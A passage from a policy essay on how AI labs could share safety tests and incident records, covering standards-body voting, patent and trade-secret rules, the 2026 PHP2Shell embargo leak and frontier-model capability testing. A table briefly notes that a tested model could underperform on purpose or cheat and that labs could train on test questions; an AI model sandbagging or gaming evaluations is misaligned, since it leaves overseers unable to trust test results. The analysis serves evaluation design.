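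Better drafting tools would solve only part of the problem, because the ballots take months. By default, ISO/IEC allow 12 weeks for the vote on a proposal, eight for comments on the committee's draft, 12 for the enquiry and six for the final ballot. That is 38 weeks, or about two and a half of METR's doubling times, without any time for writing. A committee can shorten the first vote to eight weeks, skip the comment stage and, if the draft passes the enquiry without technical changes, skip the final ballot too. It would still need 20 weeks for the ballots. ISO and IEC automatically cancel a project that hasn't reached its final ballot after 36 months, although they can extend the deadline once by up to a year.

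Some parts of a standard go out of date more slowly. A requirement to compare people using the model with people using only a search engine should still make sense in five years. A set of test tasks may last only months, because it can't distinguish safe models from dangerous ones once every new model passes all the tasks. Thresholds fall somewhere in between, since testers may need to reset them whenever the tasks change. A committee could therefore put the method in the standard and leave the tasks and thresholds to a document that is quicker to revise.

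### Faster instruments and what they give up

ISO and IEC have two quicker kinds of document. A Technical Specification is for subjects that are still developing. It needs a two-thirds vote of the committee's participating members in an eight-week ballot, and it skips the 12-week enquiry among all national bodies. A Publicly Available Specification, for urgent needs, requires only a simple majority in an eight-week ballot. It can start as another organisation's finished text, which the committee's chair can put straight to the vote. A consortium of AI labs could write a test method itself and have it published as an ISO document within months.

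Both fast routes involve less scrutiny and require less agreement. In the 26-member example, 14 votes would be enough to approve a Publicly Available Specification, even if all six labs opposed it. Committees may also publish competing specifications on the same subject, which would be a drawback for labs that want comparable results. ISO or IEC must convert or withdraw a Publicly Available Specification within six years. Roberts and Ziosi warn that the fast routes make it easier for companies to get their own preferences adopted and are still slow compared with AI development.

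ETSI's technical groups can decide much faster. A chair who circulates a proposal seven days in advance can hold an email vote that lasts as little as two days, with no quorum. Those nine days would be quick enough to replace a set of leaked test tasks. But small members are the most likely to miss such a short vote, and under ETSI's voting weights, low turnout among them would let two large labs block a proposal.

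A living document has no final version. The best-known example is the HTML standard for web pages. Editors at WHATWG, a group run by Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla, update it continuously, and W3C stopped publishing a rival version in 2019. Browser makers benefit because the standard keeps up with their software, but it is harder for auditors and legislators, who need to know which text a company followed on a given day. If a dangerous-capability test were updated this way, a score from March might not be comparable with one from June, and a lab could claim its model had become safer when only the test had changed. Dated snapshots would help if labs reported which one they used and reran older models on the new version.

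If a standard will need frequent changes, ISO and IEC can appoint a maintenance agency with specific authority to update the text, or they can keep the standard as a database. The technical management board, which also hears appeals against committees, has to approve the agency's authority. An agency would suit test tasks and thresholds, but the labs would have to trust whoever ran it.

Even a nine-day vote is too slow when someone has found a way past several labs' safeguards and is already using it. To send a warning in time, members would have to agree in advance on what triggers an alert and who receives it, and then let a small staff send it without further approval from them.

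## What patent and copyright rules cover and leave out

A standards body also has to set rules for how its members may use each other's contributions. Most of these rules deal with patents, because the owner of a patent that a standard requires can demand a fee from everyone who follows the standard.

Suppose a patented memory design saves manufacturers $1 per chip compared with the best free alternative. Before the industry picks a design, the patent's owner can charge at most about $1, because manufacturers would choose the alternative at any higher price. Then a standard adopts the patented design, and companies build their factories and products around it. If switching would now cost them another $10 per chip, the owner can charge up to $11 for the same invention, a practice economists call hold-up.

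### The Rambus case

The best-known example involves Rambus, a company that designs computer memory and licenses its patents to manufacturers. As the D.C. Circuit, a US federal appeals court, recounted in *Rambus Inc. v. F.T.C* (2008), Rambus applied for a patent on a faster kind of memory in 1990. Two years later it joined JEDEC, the standards body for memory chips, and attended its last committee meeting in December 1995. JEDEC approved memory standards in 1993 and 1999 that used four technologies over which Rambus claimed patent rights, and about 90% of production of this kind of memory came to follow those standards. From 1999 Rambus told manufacturers that they were infringing its patents and invited them to negotiate licences.

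The FTC, a US competition regulator, found that Rambus had hidden its patent interests from JEDEC and used what it learned in meetings to amend its pending applications. In 2007 the FTC capped Rambus's royalties at 0.25% for the older standard and 0.5% for the newer one, with both caps dropping to zero after three years.

The court set the order aside because the FTC couldn't say whether full disclosure would have led JEDEC to choose other technologies or only to negotiate a better price. In the court's view, losing a chance to negotiate did not harm competition. The court also doubted that Rambus had broken JEDEC's rules. Both sides agreed that Rambus held no patent essential to a JEDEC standard at the time of its last meeting, so the case depended on its plans to amend its patent applications, which JEDEC's written policy did not mention. Another court had already complained of "a staggering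 lack of defining details" in that policy.

IPWatchdog's *Patent Ambush* (2009) reported that in December 2008 a different appeals court ruled against Qualcomm in a dispute with Broadcom over Qualcomm's silence when it had a duty to disclose. But the Rambus decision gave standards bodies good reason to write their own protection instead of relying on competition law.

### From disclosure to remedy

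W3C and ETSI both start by asking members to disclose relevant patents. ETSI's patent policy (2022) expects members to make "reasonable endeavours" to report essential patents, meaning patents that nobody could avoid infringing while following the standard. A member that proposes a technical solution must point out any of its own patents that the solution might require. W3C includes a disclosure request in each specification, and anyone at a member organisation who receives it must report any patent they know of and believe to be essential. Neither body requires a patent search, so an engineer who knows nothing about their company's patents has nothing to report. W3C does directly address the conduct the FTC accused Rambus of, by requiring a member that bases patent claims on information from a working group to disclose that the application exists, even if it is still unpublished.

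At W3C, everyone who joins a working group agrees to license their essential patents without charge to anyone in the world. This commitment lasts for the life of the patents, even if the company leaves W3C, but it doesn't apply to members that never join the group.

ETSI asks for a licensing promise only when it learns of a particular patent. Its director-general then gives the owner three months to agree, irrevocably and in writing, to license the patent on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms. The promise is meant to bind anyone who later buys the patent. ETSI doesn't decide what a fair price is, and has publicly called specific licence terms "commercial matters between the companies", so companies that can't agree usually end up in court.

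W3C participants also have 150 days from the first public draft to name and exclude any patents they refuse to license for free. If a later draft for patent review adds something new, they have 60 days to exclude patents that only the new material makes essential. A participant can exclude a patent and stay in the group, or resign within 90 days of the first public draft and have no licensing obligations for that specification. ETSI has no such exclusion period, but a patent owner can decline to give the licensing promise.

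Rambus stayed silent about its patents at JEDEC and could still charge royalties, whereas W3C requires a participant that stays silent to license for free. W3C's rule might still have covered only part of what Rambus did, because a company that leaves isn't bound to license patents on material added afterwards. Two of the four disputed technologies entered a JEDEC standard more than two years after Rambus's last meeting.

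If an owner refuses to license a patent, both bodies try to change the standard. W3C convenes a patent advisory group, made up mainly of representatives of the companies in the working group and W3C's lawyers. The group can suggest designing around the patent, ending the work or withdrawing a published standard. As a last resort, it can propose accepting other licence terms, which then go to public comment and member review. ETSI's general assembly looks for another technology, and work on the standard stops if it finds none. If the standard is already published, the assembly can vote to send it back for changes and eventually ask the European Commission to step in.

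Neither body can force an owner to grant a licence. Both strongly emphasise early disclosure because the text is much easier to change before anyone has built a product.

FRAND terms let inventors earn money from a standard, and companies that depend on royalties would have less reason to join a body that demanded free licences. Royalty-free terms seem better for a common safety test, because few labs expect to rely on income from licensing test methods, and a fee for each test would discourage testing.

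### How open-source foundations do it

Open-source foundations usually get permission to use each contribution when it is submitted. Contributors to the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic gave to the Agentic AI Foundation, keep their copyright. They submit code and specifications under the standard Apache 2.0 licence, and the project releases them to the public under the same licence. ETSI, by contrast, owns the copyright in the standards it publishes.

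A foundation also needs to know that contributors have the right to give their work away. Many projects ask for a sign-off under the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short statement to that effect. The Apache Software Foundation has used a fuller contributor agreement, which the Association of Research Libraries' *SPEC Kit 340* reprints. It requires contributors whose employers have rights in their work to state that the employer has given permission, waived its rights or signed a separate corporate agreement. This would matter for a frontier lab, since a researcher might have no right to share a test method without the lab's permission.

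Under Apache 2.0, each contributor gives every user a free, permanent licence to any of its patents that the contribution infringes, either by itself or in combination with the project it joined. Jeffrey Kaufman, a lawyer at the software company Red Hat, explains in *How to make sense of the Apache 2 patent license* that this licence doesn't cover features that other people add later, even if those features fall under the contributor's patent. The grant is therefore narrower than W3C's promise, which covers the whole specification, including parts that other companies wrote.

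Foundations also hold the trademark in a project's name. Linux Foundation Europe, for example, takes ownership of its projects' trademarks and licenses them. The Linux Foundation's *Open Source Communities and Trademarks* describes communities that agree on what counts as compatible with their software and help set the rules for using the name.

An open licence allows anyone to change a safety test, so a lab could remove the hardest questions. If a foundation owned the test's name, it could stop the lab from advertising its score on the easier version as a score on the original. It couldn't stop the lab from using the easier version to decide whether to release a model.

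### What labs would contribute

Much of what labs would bring to shared safety work is secret, so trade-secret law matters at least as much as patents and copyright. Under the U.S. Code (2021), almost any business or technical information, including methods and code, can be a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because other people don't know it. The Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction, adds that facts an employee has only memorised can qualify.

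The table applies US law to six likely contributions. The patent column is the least certain because US courts reject patents on abstract ideas, including many software patents.

| Contribution | Patent | Copyright | Trade secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test questions and answers | Very unlikely | The wording, but not the facts | Yes, while secret |
| Grading rubrics | Unlikely | The wording, but not the way of grading | Yes, while secret |
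| Methods for drawing out a model's abilities | Possible | Code and longer prompts, but not the method | Yes, until someone publishes the method |
| Safeguard designs | Possible | Code and documents, but not the design idea | Yes, for unpublished details |
| Model access | No | No | Covers hidden details such as the model's weights, but not access itself |
| Incident records | No | The lab's own wording, but not the facts | Sometimes |

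The U.S. Copyright Office has a procedure for secret exams, but it doesn't fit a test that a lab runs on its own computers whenever it has a new model. *Secure tests* sets out the procedure, which treats each question and its right and wrong answers as one work. The owner files a redacted copy, and the office examines the full text under secure conditions. People must normally take the exam under supervision, at set places and on set dates, and the owner must account for every copy afterwards.

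A copyright would also do little to stop a lab from training on the questions. The lab could rewrite them, since copyright doesn't cover the underlying facts. And US developers have argued in court, with some success, that training on unaltered copyrighted text can be fair use.

Model access is a service, and none of these rights governs how a tester may use the model's answers. Trade-secret law generally allows reverse engineering, so a tester that trained its own model on answers from a rival's model might not violate that law unless a contract prohibited it.

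Whether incident records qualify as trade secrets is uncertain for a different reason. A user who finds a way past a model's safeguards already knows the method and may have told others. The lab would like to keep it quiet, but avoiding attacks and embarrassment may not count as the kind of economic value the law requires.

### Published techniques and hazardous questions

Patent rules work well for a technique that a lab has already decided to publish. OpenAI can use the Model Context Protocol in ChatGPT without worrying that Anthropic will later charge for patents covering the code it contributed under Apache 2.0. Developers had published more than 10,000 servers for the protocol by December 2025, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. Clear rights were surely not the only reason for this adoption, but few companies would have built on a competitor's protocol if they had expected to pay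 patent fees.

Even there, the protection has gaps. Companies that never took part have promised nothing, and one of them may hold a patent needed to use the technique. W3C's policy is also limited to a specification's "architectural and interoperability requirements". A rule that testers must fine-tune a model before measuring its abilities has little to do with interoperability, so a lab might be able to charge for a patent on the fine-tuning method. ETSI's definition of an essential patent explicitly includes methods. A body for AI labs could combine W3C's free licences with ETSI's broader definition.

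Trade secrets are a much bigger gap. Patent offices usually publish applications after 18 months, so a patent's owner has normally given up secrecy, and the rules need only settle who may use the invention and at what price. A licence that lets everyone use a trade secret destroys the secret. ETSI's policy explicitly excludes confidential information and trade secrets from its definition of intellectual property. Linux Foundation Europe tells participants not to contribute proprietary or confidential information to its standards unless its policies allow it.

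The patent rules sometimes let a company reveal less. A W3C participant that wants to exclude an unpublished patent application can identify the affected part of the specification without disclosing the application's text. But this only helps the company keep a secret, and labs doing joint safety work would need to share theirs.

A lab could instead patent a safeguard and then publish it, keeping some control over who uses the design. That might work for a safeguard that remains effective when attackers understand it, but it would be a bad way to share a filter that attackers could avoid once they knew what it detects.

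Open licences suit hazardous test questions even less, because the first lab to receive a set of biological-weapons questions could legally post them online. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* doesn't allow a licence to exclude any person, group or field of use. A licence that allowed only safety testing, or banned training on the questions, would therefore not be open source. W3C's free patent licence similarly rules out "restrictions on behavior of the licensee". These terms make sense for web browsers, where the aim is for everyone to use the standard.

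Some tests of misuse don't need to be secret. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues) introduced a benchmark of 110 malicious tasks for AI agents. The dataset is on Hugging Face, which lists its licence as "other" rather than a standard open licence. A list of harmful requests probably teaches an attacker little, so the case against open licences is much stronger for tests whose answer keys contain dangerous information.

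### What a contract would have to say

FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, shows how labs and testers have handled this. The research group Epoch AI explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems and owned them. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the questions and answers to anyone else. OpenAI could also see the solutions, except those to 50 held-back problems.

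The ban on training was less formal, and Epoch described it as a "verbal agreement" in a comment on *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. OpenAI may well have kept its word, but a rival lab would have had no written promise to rely on. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI still had exclusive access to some of the problems in June 2026. Labs would probably not accept a shared danger test on those terms, since one competitor would own the questions and decide who else could see them. Ownership by a neutral body would avoid that.

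Members would also need written limits on use. A contract could allow a lab to use a question only for the agreed test, and an incident record only for finding and fixing weaknesses. Otherwise a lab that received a rival's incident record could use it in a sales pitch. The contract should also forbid passing material on, since outsiders would not have agreed to its terms.

A ban on training on the test questions also has to cover training on paraphrases of them. It has to stop a lab from trying several versions of a model and keeping the one that looked safest on the test, too. Running the test leaves the questions in the lab's logs, so the lab would have to keep those logs out of its training data. Labs often fix a weakness by training a model on examples of the attack, so the contract would need to allow training on incident records for that purpose.

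Ownership is harder to settle for derived results, which include scores, transcripts of a model's answers, improved questions, and safeguards that a lab builds after reading someone else's incident report. If the shared body owned every safeguard, labs would hesitate to read the reports. If each lab could patent its own, one could read a rival's report, patent the obvious fix and charge the rival for using it, much as the FTC accused Rambus of drafting patent claims around what it heard in meetings. A reasonable compromise would let labs own their fixes but require them to license any patents based on shared material to the other members for free. The lab under test and the shared body would both need rights to the scores, or an unfavourable result could be withheld.

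Finally, a member that leaves should return or delete the material. W3C's patent promises continue after a company leaves, but a secret has to be removed from files, backups and logs. Departing staff will still remember some of it, so the duty of confidentiality has to outlast membership. Deleting files would not affect a model that had already trained on the questions. The lab would have to tell the body which models had trained on them, so that testers could use different questions on those models.

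## What each kind of body can keep secret

Labs that signed such a contract would still need somewhere to keep the material, and most standards bodies exist to publish things. Some limit who can read a draft, and open-source projects keep security flaws secret until they have a fix. These arrangements weren't designed to keep secrets for years.

### Open by default

The IETF is the most open of these bodies. Every participant accepts its *Note Well*, a notice that the IETF routinely publishes written, audio, video and photographic records of its activities. Its rules on contributions, RFC 5378, forbid confidential material and allow readers to disregard any "confidential" label, including the standard footer on a lawyer's email.

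OASIS keeps its committees' mailing lists and documents in a public archive. W3C's *Dissemination Policies* list three levels of access: public, member-only and team-only (W3C staff). Only the staff, or people they authorise, can change a document's level. Le Hégaret, who works for W3C, confirmed this in a 2017 email. Even member-only material goes to hundreds of organisations, many of which compete with each other.

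ISO restricts its working drafts to the committee and the national bodies. This helps experts speak frankly and protects ISO's income from selling standards, but many people still see the drafts, because the joint AI committee has dozens of national members, each with its own group of experts. National bodies then usually invite public comment on the enquiry draft. Open-source projects restrict almost nothing, because strangers can find mistakes only in code they can see.

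A standards body can't simply suspend these rules for AI safety work. If it closed a committee's archive, people who lost an argument would struggle to show on appeal that the chair had ignored them. The body would also risk losing the outside trust and the US recognition that come with openness. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in March 2024 that the public was entitled to see toy safety standards that formed part of EU law. A secret test would therefore be a poor candidate for a European standard with legal force.

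### Secrets inside the open world

Security flaws are the main exception. Publishing a flaw before anyone can fix it mostly helps attackers, so the finder tells the maintainers privately, they write a fix, and everyone publishes on an agreed date. Security researchers call this coordinated vulnerability disclosure and the period of silence an embargo.

Openwall, an open-source security project, runs two private mailing lists for people who handle security at operating-system distributors. Openwall limits embargoes on these lists to 14 days and prefers less than seven (*Operating system distribution security contact lists*). Whoever reported the flaw must disclose it on a public list as soon as the embargo ends, according to a 2022 summary on the oss-sec mailing list.

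Openwall also vets the members. Under criteria posted to the oss-sec mailing list in 2017, a distributor must take part in public security work and be willing to contribute. One that only rebuilds another distributor's software must show that advance notice would help it release fixes sooner. Members must also limit which employees can read the reports. Solar Designer (2017), in *accepting new members to (linux-)distros lists*, wrote that putting a report in an internal bug tracker open to employees who don't need to see it would break the rules.

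These lists work only for secrets that can eventually be made public. Solar Designer, who founded them, worried in a discussion archived by Openwall (2023) that people mistook them for "permanently-private rather than temporarily-private". Labs could use a similar list for a trick that gets past a model's safeguards, because they can eventually block it. But the answer key to a biological-weapons test never becomes safe to publish.

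Product testing keeps information secret for longer. ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, requires them to make legally enforceable commitments to keep clients' information confidential. For example, a company that wants to sell encryption products to the US government shows its source code to an accredited laboratory, one whose competence an official body has checked. The laboratory reports to the government, which publishes a certificate without revealing the code to competitors.

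This system protects the company under test, but anyone can read the requirements its product has to meet. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, the tester also has to keep the questions secret from the company.

### The PHP embargo of 2026

PHP is a programming language used by about 70% of websites. In October 2026 its maintainers fixed two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger run code on a website's server. They had kept the flaws private for ten weeks, but the embargo failed the day before the release.

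The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) reports that a PHP developer noticed signs of one flaw in 2024. The security team considered several fixes, but each had a serious drawback, such as breaking existing software. The team needed consensus and couldn't reach it, so work stalled repeatedly over months. The foundation called the delay "a structural failure", and the team has begun moving to majority decisions. Secrecy probably prolonged the deadlock, since few outsiders knew enough to push for a decision.

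On 11 August 2026 the security firm Calif, which was auditing PHP through an OpenAI programme, reported a working attack. OpenAI reported the same root cause that day, and the security company Wiz reported another route on 24 August. A small group of volunteers and paid developers receives such reports and tries to reproduce each one before giving a verdict (Daubois, 2026, *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*).

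The next people to know were those who could protect users. PHP's developers publish source code, and distributors such as Debian and Red Hat package it for people to install. Barnes (2026) reported in *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* that distributors got the patch early. Firewall companies such as Cloudflare also got notice so they could shield sites that were slow to update. OpenAI and Wiz contacted large cloud hosts that the PHP team had no links with. A foundation board member said in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) that close to 100 vendors worked under the embargo by the end.

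The team planned to publish on 22 October. Instead, events went as follows (times in UTC):

- 20 October, about 15:00: Someone posted the flaws' catalogue numbers on the forum Hacker News, with the wrong date and severity but no technical details. He later apologised and wrote that he hadn't known of any embargo, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*. The PHP team moved the release to 14:00 the next day. It couldn't sensibly publish at once, Constantin (2026), in *A structural failure*, explained, because distributors were still packaging the fix.
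- 20 October, about 20:00: Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack working on real targets. It deleted the video, but copies had spread.
- 21 October, 07:41: Chainguard, one of the distributors, released the fix more than six hours early. Attackers could now study it to work out the flaws, while most users still had nothing to install.

Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, wrote that other vendors in the group had confirmed attacks, that the usual guidelines allow early release in that case, and that he had notified the group. Nils Adermann of the PHP Foundation's board replied that people had only been probing and that nobody had consulted the PHP team. Barnes sided with Adermann because someone is always probing, so no embargo would last if probing were enough to end it.

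InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempted attack before the forum post, four days before the patches were released. But the foundation had found no working attack by the time of release. The PHP team had reserved the right to publish early if it saw "evidence of active exploitation", according to Poireault's *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (2026). The vendors evidently didn't share an understanding of what counted as evidence or who would judge it.

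Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline (Greig, 2026, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*). Mass attacks began shortly after the patches came out (Arghire, 2026, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*). Even so, *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reported that by 30 October defenders had largely averted a wave of hacks. The leak came when the fix was almost ready, and a leak in August would probably have done much more damage.

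Group members who break an embargo may face little punishment. Two days after its early release, Chainguard could still issue the catalogue numbers that identify flaws, according to *Yes — Chainguard is still a CVE CNA* (2026), a website set up to check. A group can stop warning an offender, but that would also leave its customers exposed.

AI also makes embargoes harder to keep. By Lorenc's account, Chainguard heard on 16 October only that something was coming in PHP, and found the flaw on its own that night by giving a frontier model a basic prompt. Any attacker with a similar hint could have tried the same. Fastly's *PHP2Shell* warned that companies can also expose a flaw by deploying protections too early.

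Unlike the PHP team, a frontier lab that serves a model from its own computers can update the safeguards there without waiting for distributors, so its embargoes could be shorter and involve fewer people. Developers of open-weight models don't have this option.

### Tools for sharing with some people

Security teams often need to warn a few people now and more people later. Many use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that set how widely recipients may share information. FIRST, an international association of security teams, maintains it. The third column of the table gives ways labs might use each label.

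| Label | Who may see the information | Possible use by AI labs |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Only the individuals who receive it | A trick that works on several labs' models, before anyone has a fix |
| Amber+Strict | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know | The same trick, once engineers are working on a fix |
| Amber | The same people, plus the organisation's clients who need to know | A warning to businesses that use an affected model |
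| Green | The recipient's wider professional community, but not the public | The general pattern of the attack |
| Clear | Anyone | A full report after the fix |

The labels bind only recipients who have agreed to follow them, perhaps in a membership agreement. In *TLP Is Not a Suggestion*, the internet security company Akamai pleaded with people to respect labels and embargoes, which suggests that some people were not doing so.

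Vetting reduces the number of careless or hostile recipients. The body can also remove the sender's name from a report, which encourages companies to admit problems. Anonymity works well among thousands of banks but badly among three AI labs, because if a report describes a model that browses the web in an unusual way, the other two labs may immediately recognise whose it is.

A neutral custodian, meaning an organisation with no competing product, could receive reports, remove identifying details, and decide who needs which parts. Labs might tell it things they would never tell each other. But the custodian would be the most attractive target for spies, and one disloyal employee could leak every lab's secrets. The labs in the Frontier Model Forum already share some information under an agreement they signed in March 2025.

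### Three kinds of secret

A shared AI body would hold hazardous knowledge, trade secrets and facts that create legal liability. Each needs protection from different people.

Hazardous knowledge, such as the answer key to a biological-weapons test, could help someone hurt strangers, and a court can't undo that harm by making the leaker pay damages. The best protection is to have very few copies and readers. A custodian could keep the key, grade the model's answers itself and give the lab only a score. The red label suits sharing the key with the few experts who must read it. Anonymous submission doesn't help, because the text is just as dangerous whoever wrote it.

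Trade secrets, such as the design of a safeguard or an unreleased model's scores, mainly need protection from competitors. Confidentiality agreements work better for these, since a court can order a rival to stop using the information and pay damages. A lab that shared a design without an agreement might lose trade-secret protection. A custodian whose staff work for none of the members adds protection, and it may reduce the antitrust risk of competitors swapping secrets directly. Some of these secrets need protection only until the model goes on sale.

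A lab might also report that its staff knew of a weakness for two months before a user exploited it. Other labs could learn from the report, but lawyers for a victim of the exploit could use it against the lab. A court could order someone to produce the report even if it were secure from hackers and a contract between the labs kept it confidential. Removing the lab's name helps a little, but stronger protection requires legislation. Since 2005, US law has kept reports that hospitals send to designated patient-safety organisations out of most lawsuits, although patients can still get their ordinary medical records.

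A single incident record can contain all three, so a custodian should split it up. Engineers at other labs need to know how the user got past the safeguards, but they rarely need the model's full answer or the history of who knew what.

### What courts and governments can still see

No private agreement can guarantee secrecy from the state. A US court can order a company or a custodian to hand over relevant records. The court can limit who reads them, which gives trade secrets reasonable protection, but the other side's lawyers and experts normally get access.

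A court order can also stop a lab from keeping a promise to delete data. In May 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, because news organisations suing it for copyright infringement wanted evidence. A lab that had promised to delete a rival's incident records when it left a shared body might face a similar order.

Regulators can demand information directly. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the authorities, even if they have promised each other confidentiality. Contracts also cannot reliably silence employees. US trade-secret law protects people who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official to report a suspected crime.

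Freedom-of-information laws generally don't apply to a private custodian, but they can apply to the public bodies it works with. If the custodian sent test results to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests frontier models, a journalist could request them. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that agencies can withhold commercial information if its owner keeps it private and supplied it under an assurance of privacy. That should cover most trade secrets, but a set of hazardous questions from a non-profit may not count as commercial information, and the government might have to classify it to withhold it. FIRST notes that its labels aren't meant to affect freedom-of-information laws, so a red label wouldn't by itself prevent disclosure. Many public universities in the US also have to answer records requests, so the custodian should be careful about giving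 their researchers copies.

A shared body could reduce these risks by collecting less. Labs could keep their own raw logs and send the custodian only what others need to fix the problem. The body would have to set its deletion schedule before any dispute arose, because courts can punish an organisation that destroys records once it expects a lawsuit.

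## Hosting shared tests for dangerous capabilities

A custodian can store a set of biological-weapons questions securely, but someone has to use them to test a model. That tester must protect both the questions, which the lab shouldn't see, and the model, which the lab may not have released. The industry's own shared tests have mostly avoided this problem by using public models and less dangerous questions.

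### The stages of a test

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* sets out how leading AI developers test for dangerous capabilities. Developers begin with a threat model, which describes who might cause harm and how. Biologists might conclude, for example, that most novices would fail to make a weapon because they lack laboratory skills. Testers then write questions or tasks to check whether a model can make up for the missing skills.

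The cheapest assessment compares a new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model that the developer already considers safe. If the new model scores consistently lower, the developer may stop there. A bottleneck assessment tests the model on the skills that experts think hold attackers back. A threat simulation compares how well people with and without the model carry out a safe version of much of an attack. The Frontier Model Forum considers simulations the most direct evidence. Because they are so expensive, the Forum suggests running them periodically for the whole field instead of for every release, which makes them an obvious choice for labs to share.

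The lab also has to provide a model. Some developers keep versions with weaker safeguards for testing, because a model that refuses every question shows little about what it could do, and attackers can often get past refusals. Testers try to draw out the model's full ability with good prompts, software tools, extra training and plenty of computing power. This effort can change the result. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*, a list of posts by the British government's testers, reports that raising the usual caps on computing changed how capable AI agents appeared and how fast they seemed to be improving.

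After graders score the answers, somebody has to decide what score is worrying. Developers sometimes use human experts' performance for comparison. If novices using the model still perform well below expert level, their lack of expertise probably remains an obstacle. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) reported an emerging industry consensus on a core threshold for biology. Finally, the lab or the tester decides whom to tell about the results.

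| Stage | What the lab reveals, and to whom | What could leak or go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Which attacks it thinks feasible, to other members and outside experts | A detailed description could guide an attacker. Labs could define the threat so narrowly that no model poses it |
| Test items | Any questions it contributes, to whoever holds the set | The answers could help an attacker. Labs could train on the questions |
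| Model access | An unreleased model, perhaps without safeguards, to the tester | Someone could steal or misuse the model. The lab could submit a weaker version |
| Drawing out full ability | Its best prompts, tools and training methods, to the tester | Rivals could copy the methods. The lab could hold some back, or the model could underperform on purpose |
| Scoring | The model's answers, to the graders | The answers may be hazardous. The model may cheat, and graders make mistakes |
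| Threshold | How much risk it will accept, to other members | Labs could argue for a threshold just above their own models' scores |
| Disclosure | Its result, to members, governments or the public | Attackers learn which model to use, and rivals learn how far the lab has got. The lab could publish only good results |

Labs reveal the most when they hand over a model and explain how to get the best results from it. This is also when they have the most room to cheat, because an outsider can't easily tell a weak model from one that nobody has prompted well.

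Even an honest test can miss dangers that appear only when systems are combined. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that an AI agent and a specialised biology program may be able to do things together that testing each one alone would not reveal. Attackers could also combine two models that each fail a different part of a task. A shared body that tested one model at a time would miss both cases.

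### AILuminate's hidden prompts

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, already runs a shared safety test with secret questions. Its AILuminate benchmark, released in December 2024, covers 12 categories of harm, from violent crime to bad medical advice. MLCommons has more than 24,000 prompts per language. It publishes half of them so that developers can practise, and keeps the rest hidden for the official test. Toloka's *Standardizing AI safety with MLCommons* describes how the data company helped prepare 12,000 prompts in English and French.

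MLCommons runs the official test itself. A group of AI models checks whether each response breaks written guidelines, and MLCommons gives the system one of five grades, from Poor to Excellent, both overall and for each category. The grades generally depend on how the system compares with two openly available reference models. AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024) counted public grades for more than 13 systems. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that, among the open models, Google's Gemma 2 9B and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE rated Very Good.

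A company that runs its own model could train it on prompts from the hidden half that were left in its logs. MLCommons could catch some of this by adding new prompts and checking whether a system does suspiciously better on the old ones.

AILuminate measures how often a system gives an unacceptable response with its safeguards on, so it isn't a dangerous-capability evaluation, even though one of its categories is indiscriminate weapons. Peter Mattson of MLCommons told AIwire that it deals with product safety, which he described as "Near-term, practical, business value oriented". A model that could design a pathogen would get a top grade if it always refused to, and a model could get a bad grade for readily giving instructions that were useless.

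The grades are meant to guide developers and inform buyers, but developers don't have to act on them. A body that tested for dangerous capabilities could copy the hidden prompts, the published method and the coarse grades. It shouldn't copy the comparison with reference models, because a model could become more dangerous and keep its grade if the reference models became more dangerous too.

### Who should see a biology result

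The Frontier Model Forum has dealt more directly with hazardous results. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* recommends that developers normally publish the research question, the general method, the models they tested, the main findings and a non-hazardous example question. It recommends sharing full threat models, detailed methods and detailed analysis only with trusted networks, such as government agencies, other developers and selected researchers. It would limit training data, private test sets and specific weaknesses in a model to people who need them to make a decision, usually the developer, the tester or a national-security agency.

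There are exceptions. A developer may share a weakness more widely after fixing it, or after a set period such as 12 months. A footnote suggests that labs might share their private test sets with each other through the Frontier Model Forum, which would make the Forum something like a custodian.

Many of the experts wanted developers to publish their methods for drawing out a model's abilities, because other researchers can't reproduce a result without them. But there wasn't enough agreement, so these methods ended up in the middle tier.

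The Frontier Model Forum also accepts that developers may publish less when a model has crossed a danger threshold. This is sensible for any one result, but it means the public learns most about the safest models. A company that published less than usual might also reveal that its model had crossed the threshold. A shared body could avoid both problems by releasing the same few facts about every model, whatever the result.

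All this is advice to developers, who write many of the tests themselves, run them or hire someone to do so, and decide how to respond to the results under their own safety policies. Results are hard to compare because developers run and score even the same benchmark differently. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) found that outside testers also design their studies differently from one another, because they lack technical standards, and that few organisations can do the work rigorously and securely.

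### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

OpenAI and Anthropic tried a simpler arrangement in summer 2025. Each ran its own internal safety tests on the other's public models, and both published their findings that August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through a public interface. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, which powered ChatGPT at the time. Each company relaxed some of the safeguards outside the model to keep those safeguards from interrupting the tests.

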